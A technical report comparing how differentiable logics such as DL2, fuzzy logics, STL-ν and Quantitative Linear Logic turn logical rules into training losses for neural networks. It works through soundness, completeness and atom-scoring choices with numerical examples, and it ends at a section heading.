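# Translating Logical Specifications into Differentiable Losses: Soundness and the Formal Criteria

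## What does it mean to turn a logical specification into a loss?

A differentiable logic is a tool for training a neural network to obey a rule. It consists of a formal language for writing the rule and a translation that turns every sentence of that language into a real-valued function. Training can then improve the function's value the same way it fits the network to data.

The tool exists because a network can fit the data well and still break the rule. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks trained on the data alone labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property for every input in a region, on a random sample of the test images. It did not confirm for any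 of them that the correct label would keep the highest score under every perturbation within a fixed limit.

Engineers therefore often work in a loop called continuous verification. They state a rule, train the network towards it, run the verifier, and train again if the proof fails. For example, a neural controller that keeps aircraft from colliding must never make certain unsafe decisions, and a clothing classifier may confuse a shirt with a coat but should not confuse it with a sandal. In each case the engineer knows the rule beforehand, but the training data may not contain enough examples to convey it.

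### Specifications, atoms and connectives

A specification is a statement about a network's behaviour that is either true or false. It is built from atoms, which are formulas that contain no smaller formulas. An atom is usually a comparison of two real numbers, such as "this output is at most that one". The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" build larger formulas from atoms. A formula whose parts are joined by "and" is a conjunction, and its parts are its clauses.

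Take a classifier with three possible labels, "4", "7" and "9". For each image it computes one number per label, the label's logit, and it answers with the label that has the largest logit. The image shows a 4, and the logits are 2.0 for "4", 1.5 for "7" and 2.4 for "9". The specification demands that "4" rank above both rivals:

(y₇ ≤ y₄) and (y₉ ≤ y₄)

The margin of "4" over "7" is 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5, and its margin over "9" is 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4. So the 7-clause is true, the 9-clause is false, and the conjunction is false. Flinkow and colleagues call the ten-label version of this property "classification robustness" and require it to hold for every permitted perturbation of the image. The "for every" has to be translated separately, but the two clauses are enough for a single fixed image.

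### Loss, gradient descent and the score of a formula

A loss function returns a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, so lower is better. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

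Gradient descent can't use a verdict of "true" or "false". Small changes in the weights almost always leave the verdict unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which direction is better. The translation has to replace the verdict with a number that changes gradually as the weights change.

In the running example, the obvious candidate for the loss is the size of the violation, y₉ − y₄ = 0.4. Its slope is +1 in y₉, −1 in y₄ and 0 in y₇. If gradient descent could change the logits directly, a step of size 0.1 would lower the logit of "9" to 2.3 and raise the logit of "4" to 2.1, shrinking the violation to 0.2. In a real network, gradient descent changes the logits only by updating the weights, and it uses the chain rule to compute the weights' gradients from these slopes.

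Training usually combines the logical loss with cross-entropy, because a network could satisfy many rules and still be a useless classifier. In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) write the combined loss as α times the cross-entropy plus β times the logical loss, with both constants between 0 and 1.

Larger formulas get their numbers from the bottom up. The translation first scores every atom. It then replaces each connective with an arithmetic operation on the scores of the parts, until a single number remains for the whole formula. A rule from the experiments of Flinkow and colleagues shows all three basic connectives at work. They photographed dice and trained a network to name the visible faces. Each photograph shows three faces, and opposite faces of a die never appear together, so for each opposite pair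 the network must predict exactly one:

(not p or not q) and (p or q)

Suppose an atom's score is positive when the network predicts the face, and that p scores 1.2 and q scores −0.3. Let "not" reverse the sign, "or" take the larger score and "and" the smaller. Then "not p" scores −1.2 and "not q" scores 0.3, so the left-hand bracket scores 0.3. The right-hand bracket scores 1.2, so the whole formula scores 0.3. The score is positive, and the rule does hold, because the network predicts p and not q. Other translations follow the same procedure but use different operations for "not", "or" and "and".

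### Which way is up

Papers differ on whether a high number means "true" or "false", and much confusion in the literature comes from comparing formulas with opposite signs. From here on, every formula has a truth score, where higher means truer. The loss is the score with its sign reversed, except in the fuzzy logics, where it is one minus the score.

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) defines a loss that is 0 when a specification is true and grows as the violation worsens. This report uses higher scores for truer specifications, so a DL2 loss of 0.4 becomes a score of −0.4. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) had already made the same change to match DL2 to the other logics. The fuzzy logics and the formulas in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) already use higher for truer, so they need no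 change. Flinkow and colleagues use lower for truer and reverse the sign of Varnai and Dimarogonas's formula to match, so both their version of that formula and their own connectives need a sign change. This turns their "and" from a maximum in the limit into a minimum.

### Four families and their formulas

The fuzzy logics are the oldest family, going back to Łukasiewicz and Gödel. Logicians have studied them for about a century as logics in which a statement can be partly true, with 0 for wholly false and 1 for wholly true. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, credit van Krieken and colleagues with first proposing them as differentiable logics. The fuzzy "and" is a t-norm, which is a commutative, associative and monotonic function of two scores with 1 as its identity element.

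The four t-norms are easiest to compare using each clause's shortfall, which is 1 minus its score. Gödel's "and" keeps only the largest shortfall. Łukasiewicz's adds the shortfalls, but the score can't go below 0. Yager's raises each shortfall to the power r, adds the results and takes the r-th root, with the same minimum score of 0. It equals Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approaches Gödel's as r grows. Product logic multiplies the scores themselves, like the probabilities of independent events. For clauses with scores 0.9 and 0.6, Gödel gives 0.6, Yager with r = 2 gives about 0.588, product gives 0.54 and Łukasiewicz gives 0.5.

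DL2 came out of machine learning, where Fischer and colleagues built it to train networks under logical constraints and to search for inputs that meet given constraints. Its atoms are comparisons between numbers, and a satisfied comparison has a violation of exactly 0. For "and" it adds the violations, so the sum is 0 only if every clause holds. For "or" it multiplies them, so a single satisfied part makes the product 0. It has no operation for "not", because only 0 means "true" while every positive number means "false", and no simple operation swaps the two. An engineer instead pushes the negation inwards until it reaches the comparisons, so "not (p and q)" becomes "not p or not q", and "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "x > y".

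STL-ν started in robot control. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about signals that vary over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the goal and always keeps clear of the wall". A robustness metric assigns a number to such a statement, and the traditional metric scores a conjunction by its lowest clause. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted to use the metric as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm tries out variations of a controller and moves towards the better ones. The minimum worked poorly as a reward because improving any clause but the lowest leaves it unchanged. They therefore listed the properties that an "and" for learning should have and designed one to satisfy them.

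Their "and" takes all M clauses at once. Let m be the lowest of the scores a₁, …, a_M, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m be the distance of clause i from the lowest score, relative to that score. The constant ν > 0 sets the sharpness. Then the score of the conjunction is:

- for m > 0: Σ aᵢ·e^(−ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ)
- for m < 0: Σ m·e^(dᵢ)·e^(ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·dᵢ)
- for m = 0: 0

Both sums run over all clauses. When every clause is true, the result is a weighted average of the scores, and a clause's weight falls off quickly with its distance from the lowest score. When some clause is false, the formula instead averages the values m·e^(dᵢ), which all lie between m and 0, so the result stays negative. If it averaged the raw scores, many satisfied clauses could pull the result above zero. As ν grows, the weight concentrates on the lowest-scoring clause and the result approaches the minimum.

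The case m = 0 causes a practical problem. The property "the logit of the correct label is at least the logit of every label" compares the correct label with itself, and that margin is always 0. Whenever the correct label's logit exceeds all the others, this trivial clause has the smallest margin, so the conjunction scores 0 however large the other margins are. Flinkow and colleagues point out this problem and say that STL cannot use the property in that form. The running example avoids it by including clauses only for the other labels.

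Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is based on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the late 1980s. In linear logic, statements are resources that one may not freely copy or discard, and there are two kinds of "and" and two kinds of "or". Flinkow and colleagues argue that any logic with numerical scores has to treat truth this way, because adding a violation twice is not the same as adding it once. They chose operations that machine learning already uses on quantities such as logits and losses: the sum for one kind of "and", and log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, for the other. They train with log-sum-exp, whose hardness p has the same role as ν in STL-ν. At infinite p, log-sum-exp becomes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

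The table gives the operations for two parts with scores a and b. Where a logic has more than one "and" or "or", the table shows the one Flinkow and colleagues train with.

| Translation | Score range | "and" | "or" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | −∞ to 0; true at 0 | a + b | −a·b | none; rewrite the comparisons |
| Gödel | 0 to 1; true at 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 (or 1 − a) |
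| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1; true at 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |
| Product | 0 to 1; true at 1 | a·b | a + b − a·b | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 (or 1 − a) |
| Yager, r > 0 | 0 to 1; true at 1 | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 1 − (1 − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) |
| STL-ν | −∞ to +∞; true above 0 | the weighted average above | minus the "and" of −a and −b | −a |
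| QLL, hardness p | −∞ to +∞; true from 0 up | −(1/p)·log(e^(−p·a) + e^(−p·b)) | (1/p)·log(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b)) | −a |

The sources disagree on two entries under "not". Slusarz and colleagues used 1 − a for all four fuzzy logics in 2022. Affeldt and colleagues give Gödel and product logic an abrupt version, which is 1 at a score of 0 and 0 everywhere else. They follow the logicians' convention of reading "not p" as "p implies false". The score of an implication is then the largest number whose "and" with the score of p is at most the score of the conclusion. In product logic, if p scores a, the score of "not p" is the largest b with a·b ≤ 0, because "false" scores 0, and for any a above 0 this gives b = 0. The same method gives 1 − a in Łukasiewicz logic. The difference matters for training because the abrupt version has slope 0 everywhere except at its jump, while 1 − a has slope −1 throughout.

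### One property, several numbers

The running example has margins of +0.5 for the 7-clause and −0.4 for the 9-clause. Four translations can use these margins almost directly, but the fuzzy logics first need a rule that maps each comparison to a value from 0 to 1.

In DL2, the 7-clause scores 0 because it holds, and the 9-clause scores −0.4, so their sum is −0.4. The plain minimum also gives −0.4. It is the traditional metric of signal temporal logic and the limit of both STL-ν and QLL.

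For STL-ν with ν = 3, the lowest score is m = −0.4. The 9-clause has distance 0 and weight 1. The 7-clause has distance (0.5 + 0.4)/(−0.4) = −2.25, so its weight is e^(−6.75), about 0.0012. The formula also replaces its score with −0.4·e^(−2.25), about −0.042. The weighted average of −0.4 and −0.042 is −0.3996.

For QLL with p = 1, the two exponentials are e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and e^(0.4) ≈ 1.492. Their sum is 2.098, whose logarithm is 0.741, so the score is −0.741. QLL's "and" is always below the minimum margin, here −0.4, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials exceeds the logarithm of its largest term. At p = 10, the same margins give −0.40001.

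So four translations produce three distinct numbers here. DL2 agrees with the minimum only because a single clause is false. Raise the logit of "7" from 1.5 to 2.1, so that "4" now trails both rivals, and all four separate:

| Translation | Margins +0.5 and −0.4 | Margins −0.1 and −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Minimum | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| STL-ν, ν = 3 | −0.3996 | −0.380 |
| QLL, p = 1 | −0.741 | −0.954 |

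DL2 counts both violations in full, while the minimum does not reflect the failure of the 7-clause. STL-ν scores the second case slightly higher than the first, although the network now breaks both clauses. This happens because the 7-clause's score is now closer to the lowest score, which gives it more weight in the average, and the value it adds to that average is still less negative than −0.4.

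All four scores are negative in both cases, so the property fails under every translation. The translations give different measures of how badly it fails, which affects training because the logical loss and the cross-entropy train the same network. A translation that produces larger values or steeper slopes has more influence on the weights, for reasons unrelated to the rule. Slusarz and colleagues raise this concern about STL-ν, whose unbounded range suited reinforcement learning but could unbalance a combined loss. Flinkow and colleagues address it by setting the weight of the logical loss to half the ratio of the cross-entropy gradient's length to the logical loss gradient's length. They use the same factor of one half for every logic they compare.

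### The criteria

Rescaling corrects the gradient's overall size but not its direction, and it does not ensure that a good score means the rule holds. Researchers have proposed several criteria for judging these properties. Varnai and Dimarogonas assembled most of the criteria that concern learning, while associativity and the laws of residuated lattices come from the study of logics as algebras.

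- Soundness: if the score lies in the range that stands for "true", the formula is true.
- Completeness: if the formula is true, its score lies in the range that stands for "true".
- Shadow-lifting: where all clauses of a conjunction have the same non-zero score, raising any one of them raises the score of the conjunction.
- Monotonicity: raising the score of a clause never lowers the score of the conjunction.
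- Weak smoothness: the conjunction is continuous, and its gradient is continuous wherever the lowest clause is unique.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all clause scores by a positive constant multiplies the result by the same constant.
- Min-max boundedness: the score of a conjunction lies between its lowest and its highest clause score.
- Idempotence: "p and p" has the same score as p.
- Commutativity: the order of the clauses does not change the score.
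- Associativity: the grouping of the clauses does not change the score.
- Residuated-lattice laws: minimum, maximum, a second "and" and a matching implication fit together as they do in the standard algebraic model of the fuzzy logics.

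## When does zero loss mean that the property holds?

Soundness is the criterion that lets an engineer who has trained the logical loss to zero conclude that the rule holds. However, the definition above doesn't specify which scores stand for "true" or what makes a formula true. Researchers have specified both in different ways, which is why STL-ν was judged unsound in 2023 and sound in 2024, although its definition of "and" hadn't changed.

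The meaning of zero loss also depends on the logic. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, zero is the lowest possible loss. In STL-ν and QLL, scores run from −∞ to +∞, so the loss can be negative, and zero is the boundary between false and true.

This section covers only formulas without "for all" or "there exists", evaluated on one fixed input. A network can reach zero loss on every input sampled in training and still violate the property on others.

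### Four definitions of soundness

Fischer and colleagues state that the DL2 loss is exactly 0 if and only if the formula is true, which covers both soundness and completeness. In truth scores, "x ≤ y" scores −max(x − y, 0), which is 0 exactly when x ≤ y, and "x = y" scores −|x − y|, which is 0 exactly when x and y are equal. No score is positive, so DL2's sum and product preserve this property, and every formula built from these atoms with "and" and "or" scores 0 exactly when it is true.

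Signal temporal logic uses the sign of a score instead of zero loss. A positive score means that the formula is true, a negative score means that it is false, and a score of 0 is inconclusive. Varnai and Dimarogonas relied on this rule when designing their conjunction but gave no soundness statement for it.

Ślusarz and colleagues compared scores with provability in LJ, Gentzen's proof system for intuitionistic logic. They did so because their language, LDL, has quantifiers over infinitely many values, and no procedure can decide the truth of every formula in such a language. They call a translation sound if every formula with the same score as the constant "true" has a proof in LJ, and complete if every formula with a proof in LJ has that score.

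Intuitionistic logic is stricter than classical logic, since "p or not p" requires a proof of one side. Ślusarz and colleagues add a rule that settles each comparison of two numbers by calculation, so every atom is either provable or refutable. By the rules for the connectives, the same holds for every larger formula without quantifiers. For these formulas, the difference from classical logic disappears, and the provable formulas are exactly the true ones.

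Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, returned to ordinary Boolean truth and required agreement on falsity as well. A formula with the same score as the constant "true" must be true, and one with the same score as the constant "false" must be false. They wrote this definition for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs and is now called Rocq.

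The proofs need the clause about "false" if the logic has a "not". In a fuzzy logic, "not p" scores 1 when p scores 0, so to conclude that "not p" is true, we must know that a score of 0 means p is false. Ślusarz and colleagues prove the two halves together for the same reason.

| Definition | Scores for "true" | Scores for "false" | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (DL2) | 0 | below 0 | Boolean truth, in both directions |
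| Sign test (signal temporal logic) | above 0 | below 0 | Boolean truth; 0 settles nothing |
| Ślusarz and colleagues | the score of the constant "true" | the score of the constant "false" (used in the proofs) | provability in LJ |
| Affeldt and colleagues, 2024 | the score of the constant "true"; for STL-ν, 0 and above | the score of the constant "false"; for STL-ν, below 0 | Boolean truth |

Agreement on both truth and falsity doesn't guarantee completeness if some scores lie between the constants for "true" and "false". A fuzzy score of 0.4 equals neither constant, so the 2024 definition doesn't cover it. If every possible score stands for either "true" or "false", completeness follows, because a true formula can't have a score that stands for "false".

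The vocabulary changed again in 2026, when Affeldt and colleagues used "adequate relative to the Boolean Logic" for agreement with truth and kept "soundness" mainly for systems of proof rules. In their usage, a system is sound if everything it derives holds under the numerical interpretation. This runs in the opposite direction, from proofs to scores. Łukasiewicz logic has a sound proof system in this sense but is not adequate. Without knowing about this change in terms, readers who compare the 2024 and 2026 tables will think that the verdict on Łukasiewicz logic changed.

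### Why Gödel and product are sound and Łukasiewicz and Yager are not

In Gödel logic, "and" is the minimum of two scores, which is 1 only if both are 1, and "or" is the maximum, which is 1 only if at least one of them is. Product logic uses the product for "and", which for scores between 0 and 1 is also 1 only if both are 1. Its "or" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 only if a or b is 1. With 1 − a as "not" and the matching facts about scores of 0, induction over the formula shows that both logics are sound. Ślusarz and colleagues proved this on paper, and Affeldt and colleagues confirmed it in Coq.

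The Łukasiewicz "or" breaks the induction because it adds the scores and caps the sum at 1, so two disjuncts that score 0.5 each give a score of 1. In the 2024 formalisation, a false comparison "x ≤ y" between positive numbers scores 1 − (x − y)/(x + y). For "3 ≤ 1" this gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The formula "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" therefore scores 1 and has zero loss, although it is false.

Training can't correct this mistake because the loss is already at its minimum. When the sum exceeds 1, the cut-off also makes the slope zero. For example, "5 ≤ 3" scores 0.75, so two copies add up to 1.5, and small changes to the numbers leave the loss at exactly 0.

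Yager logic has the same defect, and its severity depends on the parameter r. A disjunction of two formulas that both score s reaches 1 when s is at least 2^(−1/r). This threshold is 0.5 at r = 1, about 0.71 at r = 2 and about 0.93 at r = 10, and it approaches 1 as r grows. Adding disjuncts lowers the threshold. With ten disjuncts it is 10^(−1/r), or about 0.32 at r = 2. Affeldt and colleagues report that they first tried to prove Yager sound by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, and noticed the error only when they could not complete the proof in Coq.

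Ślusarz and colleagues trace the failure to implication instead. The Łukasiewicz implication scores 1 whenever the premise scores no higher than the conclusion. In "if not (5 ≤ 3), then 5 ≤ 3", the premise is true but scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the conclusion is false but scores 0.75. The implication is therefore false but scores 1. In an appendix, they call Łukasiewicz logic sound for a language that leaves out either negation or implication. The half-true disjunction contains neither, so soundness would also require leaving out the capped "or".

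An engineer can avoid the counterexample and keep Łukasiewicz logic by using the maximum for "or", because the maximum of two partly true statements is never fully true. In their 2026 version, Affeldt and colleagues give every fuzzy logic both this "or" and the logic's own sum-like one.

The same 2026 version replaces 1 − a with the abrupt "not" described earlier, which causes a new problem for Gödel and product logic. Since "5 ≤ 3" scores 0.75, "not (5 ≤ 3)" now scores 0, the score of a false formula, although it is true. "Not not (5 ≤ 3)" then scores 1, although it is false. The 2024 soundness theorems for these two logics therefore depend on 1 − a and don't hold for the abrupt "not". The later results about proof systems and residuated lattices are unaffected, because they don't compare scores with Boolean truth.

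All of these counterexamples depend on false atoms scoring above 0. If every false atom scored 0 and every true one scored 1, the connectives of all four fuzzy logics would reproduce the ordinary truth tables. But then the scores would have no slope, so gradient descent would again have no direction to follow.

### True formulas with a positive loss

Fuzzy logics are also incomplete. Ślusarz and colleagues give the example "not (5 ≤ 3)". The comparison "5 ≤ 3" scores 0.75, so its negation scores 0.25, which is far from 1 although the negation is true. The true formula therefore has a higher loss (0.75) than the false one (0.25).

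The 0.75 comes from the ratio rule above. The paper's table of definitions lists a different rule, based on the hyperbolic tangent, which would give about 0.04 for "5 ≤ 3" and 0.96 for its negation. The negation is below 1 under both rules.

More training doesn't remove the remaining loss. Under the ratio rule, "not (x ≤ 3)" scores (x − 3)/(x + 3) for any x above 3. The score is 0.25 at x = 5 and about 0.94 at x = 100, and it never reaches 1 for any finite x. The logical loss therefore keeps pushing x upwards long after x exceeds 3, and it competes with the cross-entropy.

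The result depends on how the rule is written. An engineer can write the same requirement as "3 ≤ x and 3 ≠ x". At x = 5 both atoms are true and score 1, so the conjunction scores 1 in every fuzzy logic. True comparisons always score 1 under the ratio rule, an "and" of scores that are all 1 is 1, and an "or" with at least one score of 1 is 1. All four fuzzy logics are therefore complete for formulas that use only comparisons, "and" and "or". The incompleteness arises when "not" is applied to a partial score.

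### Almost zero

A soundness theorem applies only when the loss is exactly zero, but training usually stops at a loss near zero. It therefore matters how false a formula can be when its loss is small, and this depends heavily on the connective.

In DL2, the loss of a conjunction is the sum of its clauses' violations, so if the loss is 0.01, no clause is violated by more than 0.01. The loss of a disjunction is the product of the violations. Two disjuncts that are both violated by 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and three give 0.001. If a disjunction of n parts has loss t, the only guarantee is that the smallest violation is at most the n-th root of t. With ten disjuncts and a loss of 0.001, the smallest violation can be as large as about 0.5.

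Product logic has the same weakness, because its "or" multiplies the disjuncts' shortfalls from 1. Ten half-true disjuncts score 1 − 2^(−10), about 0.999, while Łukasiewicz logic scores the same formula 1. Product logic is sound and Łukasiewicz is not, but their scores on this formula differ by only about 0.001, which is too small to matter in a training run with a stopping threshold of 0.01.

Gödel's maximum gives 0.5, the score of the best disjunct. If a Gödel disjunction has a loss of 0.01, then some disjunct has a loss of 0.01, no matter how many disjuncts there are. Gödel logic is safer than DL2 or product logic in this respect, though its conjunction passes gradient to only one clause at a time.

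### The problem with a score of zero

In DL2 and STL-ν, an equality x = y scores −|x − y|, so "3 = 3" scores 0, the best score an equality can have. STL-ν negates a formula by reversing the sign of its score, so "not (3 = 3)" also scores 0. Whether 0 stands for "true" or "false", both formulas get the same truth value.

DL2 avoids the clash by rewriting "not (3 = 3)" as "3 ≠ 3". It has a separate rule for ≠, which gives 0 when the two numbers differ and −ξ when they are equal, where ξ is a positive constant. So the true statement "3 = 3" scores 0 and the false statement "3 ≠ 3" scores −ξ.

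An operation on scores could do the same job only by sending 0 to some negative number and every negative number to 0, which makes it flat everywhere except for a jump at 0. The rewriting, however, needs access to the inside of the formula. Ślusarz and colleagues point out that one can't push a negation through some constructs of a richer language, such as function definitions.

They prove DL2 sound for "and", "or" and quantifiers, and label it "sound and incomplete" in the heading. They leave completeness aside because DL2 lacks "not" and implication, and they don't present a true formula that DL2 scores below 0. But the equivalence of Fischer and colleagues makes DL2 complete for the quantifier-free formulas it can express.

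Whether STL-ν is sound depends on which scores count as true. Varnai and Dimarogonas never assigned a score to the constant "true", and Ślusarz and colleagues remark that this alone rules out a soundness theorem for the original version. They tried +∞, the top of the scale. Soundness then holds, but only vacuously, because no comparison of two numbers scores +∞. For example, "3 ≤ 5" scores 2 and "3 = 3" scores 0. One could score every true comparison +∞ and every false one −∞, but this would destroy the continuity and smoothness for which Varnai and Dimarogonas had designed the logic. Ślusarz and colleagues concluded that STL-ν is neither sound nor complete.

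A year later, Affeldt and colleagues proved a soundness theorem by letting every score of 0 or more stand for "true" and every score below 0 for "false", and by removing "not" from the language. They describe the result as the first soundness proof for any fragment of this logic.

The main step of the proof is that a conjunction with a score of at least 0 has no clause below 0, because the STL-ν formula gives a negative result whenever the lowest clause is negative. Conversely, if no clause is negative, the conjunction is either 0 or an average of positive numbers. The same argument works for disjunction with the signs reversed. Since every real number lies in one of the two ranges, the theorem also gives completeness for formulas without negation. For these formulas, the 2023 verdict therefore changed from neither sound nor complete to both.

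The change also stops the trivial clause y₄ ≤ y₄ from making the verdict wrong. This clause holds the conjunction at 0 whenever "4" scores higher than every other class, and the 2024 definition counts that 0 as "true". The clause still damages training.

Affeldt and colleagues considered keeping "not" and removing 0 from the scale. They rejected this because it complicates the scoring of comparisons and leaves a point where the function has no derivative. They suggest an approximate zero for later work.

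In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues interpreted STL-ν scores differently, treating positive scores as true, negative scores as false, and 0 as neither. Negation reverses the sign of a score, so it correctly swaps true and false. The average in the conjunction also has the right sign whenever no score is 0. A positive score therefore guarantees truth and a negative score guarantees falsity, even when the language includes "not". Completeness fails instead, because no equality can score above 0, and so "3 = 3" and "3 ≤ 3" never count as true.

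An engineer who prefers the 2024 definition can rewrite a negated rule the way DL2 does, but this produces strict inequalities, and scoring those raises other difficulties.

### QLL at finite hardness

At infinite hardness, where QLL's connectives are the minimum and the maximum, the sign of the score correctly shows whether a formula without "not" holds. A minimum is at least 0 exactly when every clause is, and a maximum is at least 0 exactly when some disjunct is. Flinkow and colleagues base the link between QLL and the literal specification on this limit. But QLL is used because its log-sum-exp connectives send gradient to every clause, which they do only at finite hardness. A short calculation shows whether the guarantee also holds there.

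Let a conjunction have n clauses with scores a₁, …, aₙ, and let m be the lowest. QLL scores it as −(1/p)·log(Σ e^(−p·aᵢ)). The largest term in the sum is e^(−p·m), so the sum lies between e^(−p·m) and n·e^(−p·m). Taking logarithms and dividing by −p gives

m − log(n)/p ≤ score of the conjunction ≤ m.

The score never exceeds the minimum m, so if the score is at least 0, every clause is true. A finite-p conjunction is therefore sound. It isn't complete, because the loss can be positive when the conjunction is true. At p = 5, for example, two clauses that both hold with a margin of 0.1 score 0.1 − log(2)/5, or about −0.039, so training pushes the margins slightly higher than the rule requires.

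For a disjunction the same steps give a bound on the other side of the maximum M:

M ≤ score of the disjunction ≤ M + log(n)/p.

The score never falls below the maximum, so every true disjunction scores at least 0, but some false ones do too. At p = 5, two disjuncts that are each false by 0.13 give a score of −0.13 + 0.139, or about +0.009, so the formula passes the sign test although neither disjunct is true. In the running example, if "4" trails its two rivals, with margins of −0.1 and −0.4, and the rule requires "4" to beat at least one of them, the disjunction is false but scores +0.454 at p = 1.

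The size of the possible error depends on the number of terms and on the hardness:

| log(n)/p | p = 1 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| n = 10 | 2.303 | 0.461 | 0.230 | 0.023 |

These errors are in the same units as the atoms, usually differences of logits, so an error of 2.3 can hide a serious violation, while an error of 0.02 rarely matters. Raising p shrinks the error but also brings the connectives closer to the minimum and maximum, which pass gradient to only one part.

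The engineer can instead keep p moderate and raise the threshold. If a disjunction of n atoms scores at least log(n)/p, its largest atom score is at least 0, so the disjunction is true. In a nested formula, each path from the top to an atom has a total, which is the sum of log(n)/p over the disjunctions on that path. The finite score can exceed the exact one by at most the largest of these totals. Conjunctions add nothing, and a "not" swaps the roles of "and" and "or" beneath it.

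QLL's linear connectives have the opposite pattern. On finite numbers, the linear "and" and the linear "or" are both plain addition. In the running example, the margins of +0.5 for the 7-clause and −0.4 for the 9-clause add up to +0.1. This positive sum is correct for "or" because one clause holds, but wrong for "and" because the 7-clause's surplus outweighs the 9-clause's failure. DL2 also adds, but it avoids this error because a satisfied comparison scores exactly 0 and has no surplus to offset a failure.

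| QLL connective at finite p | A score of at least 0 guarantees truth | Every true formula scores at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| log-sum-exp "and" | yes | no |
| log-sum-exp "or" | no | yes |
| linear "and" (sum) | no | yes |
| linear "or" (sum) | yes | no |

An unsound "or" inside a formula doesn't always make the whole formula unsound. The dice rule, (not s or not t) and (s or t) for each opposite pair, is an example. Give the two atoms the scores s and t, and write S = e^(p·s) and T = e^(p·t). Both disjunctions can overshoot. When the conjunction combines them, however, the score of the pair simplifies to

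(1/p)·log((S + T)/(1 + S·T)).

This is positive exactly when S + T > 1 + S·T, which rearranges to (S − 1)(T − 1) < 0. Since S exceeds 1 exactly when s is positive, and likewise for T and t, the score is positive exactly when s and t have opposite signs, meaning the network predicts one face and not the other. The errors of the two disjunctions therefore cancel, and the sign is right at every hardness. The full rule joins three such pairs with a log-sum-exp "and", which can be negative when all three hold but is positive only when they do. A positive score for the dice rule therefore guarantees that the rule holds for that photograph, even at p = 1.

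## How should a comparison such as x ≤ y be scored, and does the unit matter?

The soundness results above mostly concern the connectives, but every number in a formula enters through an atom, such as x ≤ y. Two translations with the same "and" can train a network differently if only one stops rewarding a comparison as soon as it holds. Changing the unit of the compared numbers, which might be metres or the arbitrary scale of a network's logits, can also change which clause the training concentrates on.

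### Four scorings of x ≤ y

DL2 clips the difference between the two numbers at 0, while STL-ν and QLL keep the signed difference y − x. The fuzzy logics use one of the two rules mentioned earlier. Ślusarz and colleagues list the rule based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from −1 to 1. Affeldt and colleagues used the ratio rule, or relative difference, in 2024.

The table applies all four to the running example, where the logits are 2.0 for "4", 1.5 for "7" and 2.4 for "9". The last column shows how fast the score rises as x falls once the comparison holds.

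| Scoring | Score of x ≤ y | 2.4 ≤ 2.0 (false) | 1.5 ≤ 2.0 (true) | Slope once it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped difference (DL2) | −max(x − y, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed difference (STL-ν, QLL) | y − x | −0.4 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent (fuzzy) | 1 − max(tanh(x − y), 0) | 0.620 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative difference (fuzzy, positive numbers) | 1 − max((x − y)/(x + y), 0) | 0.909 | 1 | 0 |

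Three of the four scorings become constant as soon as the comparison holds. If the logit for "4" is 0.001 above the logit for "7", DL2 no longer pushes them apart, although a tiny change to the image could reverse their order. An engineer who wants a margin has to write it into the rule, for example as x + 0.5 ≤ y. The clipped score then pushes the logits apart until they differ by 0.5.

The signed difference needs no such buffer, but the loss of a single signed atom has no minimum, so it competes with the cross-entropy even when the comparison already holds by a wide margin. A later section covers experiments on which of the two behaviours trains better.

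The scorings also differ in slope when the comparison is false. The clipped and signed differences have a slope of 1 for violations of any size. The slope of the tanh score, 1 − tanh²(x − y), falls from 0.86 at a violation of 0.4 to 0.07 at 2 and 0.0002 at 5, so the largest violations get the smallest gradients. At a violation of 20, tanh rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, and the computed gradient is zero.

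When x and y are positive and x ≤ y is false, the relative-difference score simplifies to 2y/(x + y). It rises at a rate of 2y/(x + y)² as x falls and 2x/(x + y)² as y rises. For the 9-clause these rates are 0.207 and 0.248, so gradient descent raises the logit of "4" slightly faster than it lowers the logit of "9". With the other three scorings, the two rates are always equal. The relative difference also depends on the size of the numbers, and logits ten times larger make both rates ten times smaller.

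### The relative difference on negative numbers

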